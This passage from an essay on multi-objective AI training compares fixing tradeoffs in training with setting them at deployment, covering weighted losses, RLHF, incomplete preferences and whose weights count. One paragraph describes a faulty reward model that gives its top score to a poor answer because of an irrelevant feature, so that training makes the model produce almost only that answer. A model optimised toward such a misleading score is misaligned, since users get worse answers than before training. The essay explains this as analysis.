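The diminishing-value condition is also strict. Gans proves that the usual way of weighting two classes satisfies it only if neither weight is above 1, the value both have in the unweighted loss, so any unequal weighting with an average of 1 breaks it. With a weight of 1.5 on ill patients and 0.5 on healthy ones, the weighted loss gives a stronger incentive than the unweighted loss to distinguish among patients whose probability of illness is below 0.25, and a weaker incentive to distinguish among those above it. The resulting predictor could be sharper for low-risk patients and vaguer for high-risk ones, and the theorem doesn't rank such a predictor against the unweighted one. Developers could satisfy the condition by dividing both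 weights by 1.5, but this shrinks the whole loss relative to the cost of learning, which itself discourages learning. In one set of experiments on everyday images, Autor and colleagues kept the average weight at 1, which breaks the theorem's condition, and weighted training still did worse. The advice may therefore hold in cases the proof doesn't cover.

It does not hold everywhere. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) considers problems such as a shop that must order stock before it knows demand, where leftovers and shortages have different costs. The shop can fit a model of demand and then choose the best order, or fit the model directly to minimise the cost of its orders. Fitting demand first makes very costly mistakes rarer when the model is nearly right, but fitting to costs does better when the model is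 sufficiently wrong. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) had found the same reversal for large samples. A wrong model can't be accurate everywhere, so it helps to train it with regard to where accuracy matters. Gans's users, by contrast, can always recover correct probabilities from the predictor's output.

People may also use probabilities badly. Gans cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists often overrode confident AI predictions with their own less accurate judgements. He models this by adding a penalty for attention, proportional to the information a prediction carries. For a doctor who assigns a loss of 1 to each false alarm and each miss, the sharp predictor carries 0.28 bits and gives an average loss of 0.2, while the blurred one carries 0.12 bits and gives an average loss of 0.3.

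| Attention cost per bit | What serves this doctor best |
|---|---|
| below 0.63 | the sharp predictor |
| from 0.63 to 1.68 | the blurred predictor |
| above 1.68 | ignoring both |

Above 1.08 per bit, the doctor would ignore the sharp predictor if it were the only one available. This measure of attention is debatable, since reading "0.8" takes no more effort than reading "0.7". Gans also points out that a simpler display could remove the problem. A system could keep the sharp predictor and show only "treat" or "don't treat", although someone would then have to set the threshold for recommending treatment.

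### Training on human feedback

Developers of language models build preferences into training when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their verdicts, and further training makes high-scoring answers more common while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. Gans shows that, in the ideal case, an answer's new probability is proportional to

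original probability × e^(score/λ),

where a lower λ means stronger training.

Suppose the original model's answers lead to A+, B and C equally often, and training scores them with a weight of 0.5. At λ = 1, the trained model's answers lead to A+ 55 per cent of the time and to B 33 per cent. At λ = 0.1, they lead to A+ more than 99 per cent of the time. A user whose weight is 0.4 would be better off with B, but would then need about 150 attempts on average to get it, compared with three before training. Gans calls this loss a "capability tax". He proves that when training is strong enough and users' weights favour different answers, choosing the best answer after the weights are known does strictly better.

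That comparison favours the later choice because it assumes that searching all the original model's answers takes users no time or effort. Gans finds that feedback training helps when everyone has the same stable objective and the reward model measures it correctly. In that case, the trained model's answers stochastically dominate the original's in quality, which matters most when there is time for only one answer. Models that take weights on the objectives as an input fall between these cases, since they are trained on many weightings instead of one.

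A faulty reward model can reverse the benefit. In one of Gans's examples, the original model's answers are acceptable 74 per cent of the time on average. A rare answer, acceptable only 40 per cent of the time, gets the highest score because of an irrelevant feature, and strong enough training makes the model give almost nothing else. Using the same scores to choose among answers at deployment would also favour the bad one whenever it appeared, but developers could then replace the reward model without retraining the model that produces the answers.

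### When the user can't rank the options

Postponing the tradeoff works best when the missing weights will become known. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives the example of weights that represent fluctuating commodity prices, which are unknown during training but can be looked up at deployment.

A user's weights may never become known. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) describes a "decision support" case in which nobody can state the user's utility function, so the user selects from the solutions the system has found. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) likewise treats selection as a separate phase, which is unnecessary only if the weights are known before planning or learning begins. Selection is easy for someone who can't put their preference into numbers but knows, on seeing A+ and B, that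 they want B.

Another user might still be unable to rank A+ and B after seeing them. Suppose this user's preferences allow every weight from 0.4 to 0.6.

1. The developers have no reason to choose one weight in this range, so they let the user set it.
2. At 0.4 the system selects B, and at 0.6 it selects A+.
3. The user's preferences favour neither setting over the other.
4. So whatever leads the user to one of these settings, such as a guess, a mood or the starting position of a slider, also decides between A+ and B.

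The developers have avoided making an arbitrary choice by passing it to the user. Gans's theorems can't settle that choice, because they compare expected losses for a user who has already decided how much each error matters. In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) make the related point that an AI system with a list of scores for helpfulness, privacy and so on still needs a rule for choosing what to do.

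Better predictions settle some of the missing comparisons. Suppose a doctor can't decide whether false alarms are three times as bad as misses or the reverse. With the sharp predictor, both views lead to treating at 0.8 and not at 0.2. With the blurred predictor, they lead to different decisions for every patient. In this example, preference-free training means the doctor doesn't have to judge the tradeoff. But better predictions wouldn't help the user choosing between A+ and B, who already knows both options' scores.

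Information can hurt an agent that has a set of probability distributions instead of one. In *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014), an agent knows the probability of an event but not how the event relates to a signal. If that probability is 0.9 and the agent ignores the signal, it can predict the event and be right 90 per cent of the time. If it updates every distribution it considers possible, its probabilities for the event range from 0 to 1 whatever the signal, and it no longer has a reason to predict one result over the other. If it then tosses a coin, it will be right half the time. More information is never worse for an agent with one probability distribution and one utility function, but this isn't true of every agent with sets of them.

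### What the later choice adds

Even an unresolved tradeoff can be easier to handle at deployment, because the available options are then known. Developers who fix a weight in advance implicitly rank every possible pair of options, whereas a user needs to compare only the options that actually arise. If scores on two objectives are independent and follow the same normal distribution, weights from 0.4 to 0.6 give conflicting rankings for about one random pair in eight. A user whose incomplete preferences allow any weight in that range can therefore rank most pairs, and needs another way to choose only for the rest.

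The user also knows the context. Someone who can't say in general how speed compares with thoroughness may know that today's report is due in an hour. This helps when the incompleteness is tentative and the user has the missing facts by the time they decide. If the user thinks no comparison is correct, the deadline changes the options' scores but may leave them just as incomparable.

The person choosing may be the one who lives with the result. A user who picks A+ for no particular reason doesn't impose that choice on anyone else. The user can also commit to one of the objectives, as Chang describes, which developers can't do on someone else's behalf. However, the business that deploys a system often sets the weights, and its customers then have no more say than if the developers had set them.

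Making the tradeoff at deployment replaces one choice with many. Suppose a million users have settled weights, evenly spread from 0.4 to 0.6. A system fixed at 0.5 gives all of them A+, although 29 per cent would be better off with B. If every user could set the weight, the average total would rise by only about 0.1, but the gain would go entirely to that 29 per cent. If instead each user's preferences allow any weight in that range, we can't say that anyone gains by this measure. Separate settings may still be worth having, since a mistake in one user's setting doesn't affect everybody else.

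### Two sessions with different weights

Separate choices can also undermine each other. Suppose an assistant negotiates a user's working conditions, which it scores on pay and free time. The user starts with A+.

| Session | Weight on pay | Offer | Totals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.4 | B for A+ | 5.6 against 4.9 | B |
| Friday | 0.6 | A for B | 5.6 against 4.4 | A |

The user ends the week with A = (8, 2), which is worse than A+ at both weights. The assistant followed a complete ranking in each session, but the sessions together reproduce the simple money pump. A system with one fixed weight would never have made both swaps, because it would have rejected A at 0.4 and B at 0.6.

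With a shared record of refused options, the assistant could warn the user before Friday's swap. Whether it should also refuse A depends on why the weight changed. If the user could have set either weight on either day, refusing A goes against none of their preferences. But if the user has since learned they need more money, and A+ is no longer available, A is now the better option and the record shouldn't prevent the swap. The assistant can't tell from the two settings alone which case applies.

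Remembering refused options doesn't help when each session concerns a different person. Suppose a clinic uses the blurred predictor, and its staff can't agree on how to weigh misses against false alarms. In one session they assign a loss of 3 to a miss and 1 to a false alarm, and treat a patient whose probability of pneumonia is 0.3. In the next they swap the losses and leave a patient at 0.7 untreated. If sessions kept alternating this way, the average loss per patient would be 1.4 under either weighting. Treating only the patients at 0.7 would reduce it to 0.6, and even tossing a coin for each patient would reduce it to 1. To avoid this pattern, the staff need one policy for all their patients, even if their values don't determine which weighting to use.

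### Defaults and responsibility

Many users will never change a setting, so the default determines the tradeoff for them, as a fixed weight would have. Zhou and colleagues mention "conservative defaults" among the procedures for cases where a weighted sum is inappropriate, but people can disagree about which option is conservative. One doctor might think it cautious to treat in case the patient is ill, while another might think it cautious to withhold a drug until the diagnosis is clearer.

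Developers could remove the default and make every user choose a weight, which would make the tradeoff visible but wouldn't give users a preference they lack. In Gerasimou's experiment, people who had to choose were less consistent than those who could wait. A system could instead show what A+ and B would mean in practice, let users leave the question open where delay is possible, and avoid recording a forced choice as a preference.

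Making the tradeoff at deployment makes responsibility easier to trace. Gans argues that people can audit, debate and update a separate decision rule without retraining the predictor, and he gives fairness requirements as an example. A clinic that sets its treatment threshold at 0.75 has to take responsibility for that number, whereas the people who rely on a system may never see a weight inside its training loss. This openness is valuable even when nobody can prove that 0.75 is right.

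Developers can't pass all the responsibility on to users, however. They choose the objectives, the scales and the default, and they determine whether the controls work. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) tests existing ways of steering a language model towards chosen values by changing its internal activity. These methods raised the emphasis on all values about equally, rather than mainly on the requested one. A user who asked for more weight on one value wouldn't have got the tradeoff they chose, and it would be unfair to hold them responsible for the result merely because there was a setting.

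### Whose weights count

Training on human feedback gives influence to the people who compare the answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that a standard reward model combines conflicting judgements much as the Borda count, a voting rule, does. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the model ranks answers by how often people prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative.

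Suppose 55 per cent of the annotators use a weight of 0.5 and rank A+ first, B second and C last. The other 45 per cent use a weight of 0.2 and rank B first, C second and A+ last. A+ beats each of the others 55 per cent of the time. B beats A+ 45 per cent of the time and always beats C, for an average of 72.5 per cent. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although a majority prefers A+ to either alternative. Without C in the comparisons, it would rank A+ first. The developers may never have decided to favour B, but B comes first because of their method and the answers they chose to compare. Halpern and colleagues add that the annotators are a small subset of the people whose judgements the model is supposed to represent.

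Letting each user set the weights avoids this averaging, but it also lets the user decide for anyone else the choice affects. Suppose a navigation app trades a driver's time (the first score) against quiet for the people who live along the road (the second). A driver who sets the weight on time to 1 gets A+. The residents' score would have been 8 under B, but they don't use the app, so they have no say in the weight. They could object to this choice as strongly as to a weight fixed by the developers, and might find it harder to know whom to ask for a change.

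A minimum score can protect residents and still leave drivers some choice. If the app guarantees residents at least 3, it excludes A+, and a driver who cares only about time takes C. The driver can still choose between B and C, but someone had to decide that 3 was enough for residents, and a minimum of 2.5 would have allowed A+. If the people affected disagree about the minimum, they need a way to settle it together, because they share the road and setting their own private weights won't give them a single decision about it.

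### Tradeoffs worth fixing in training

These cases give developers good reason to settle some tradeoffs before deployment. Zhou and colleagues argue that a helpful answer doesn't make a privacy violation acceptable, and that an immediate user's request doesn't justify harmful instructions. *Position* (2026), a paper on how AI systems should respond to people's differing values, proposes setting a non-negotiable floor first, then letting users adjust legitimate tradeoffs above it. A user who wants to harm others may have a complete ranking and know exactly which weight serves it, so good information and a well-designed control would make the problem worse.

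Some apparent tradeoffs don't need a user control. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained language models on answers that people had scored for different qualities, and varied the weight given to each quality. Scores for helpfulness and correctness favoured different answers in only 3 per cent of pairs, and both qualities improved at every weight tested under the longer training limit. Scores for helpfulness and brevity favoured different answers in 77 per cent of pairs, and no weight improved both under the same limit. Developers could therefore train for correctness and let users choose the length. The rate of disagreement was a less reliable guide to conflict when GPT-4 scored the answers. It predicted little conflict between helpfulness and truthfulness, but truthfulness scores fell at every weight. Long and repetitive answers explained much of the fall, so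 developers who relied on the scores alone might have offered users a choice between two objectives that hardly conflicted.

A fixed tradeoff also suits decisions that leave no time for a choice, and cases where consistency matters more than individual variation. The clinic's patients have a claim to the same threshold whoever is on duty. But a hospital can fix a threshold without building it into what the predictor learns. It can train the predictor without preferences, adopt one threshold for every session, and revise it when doctors and patients object.
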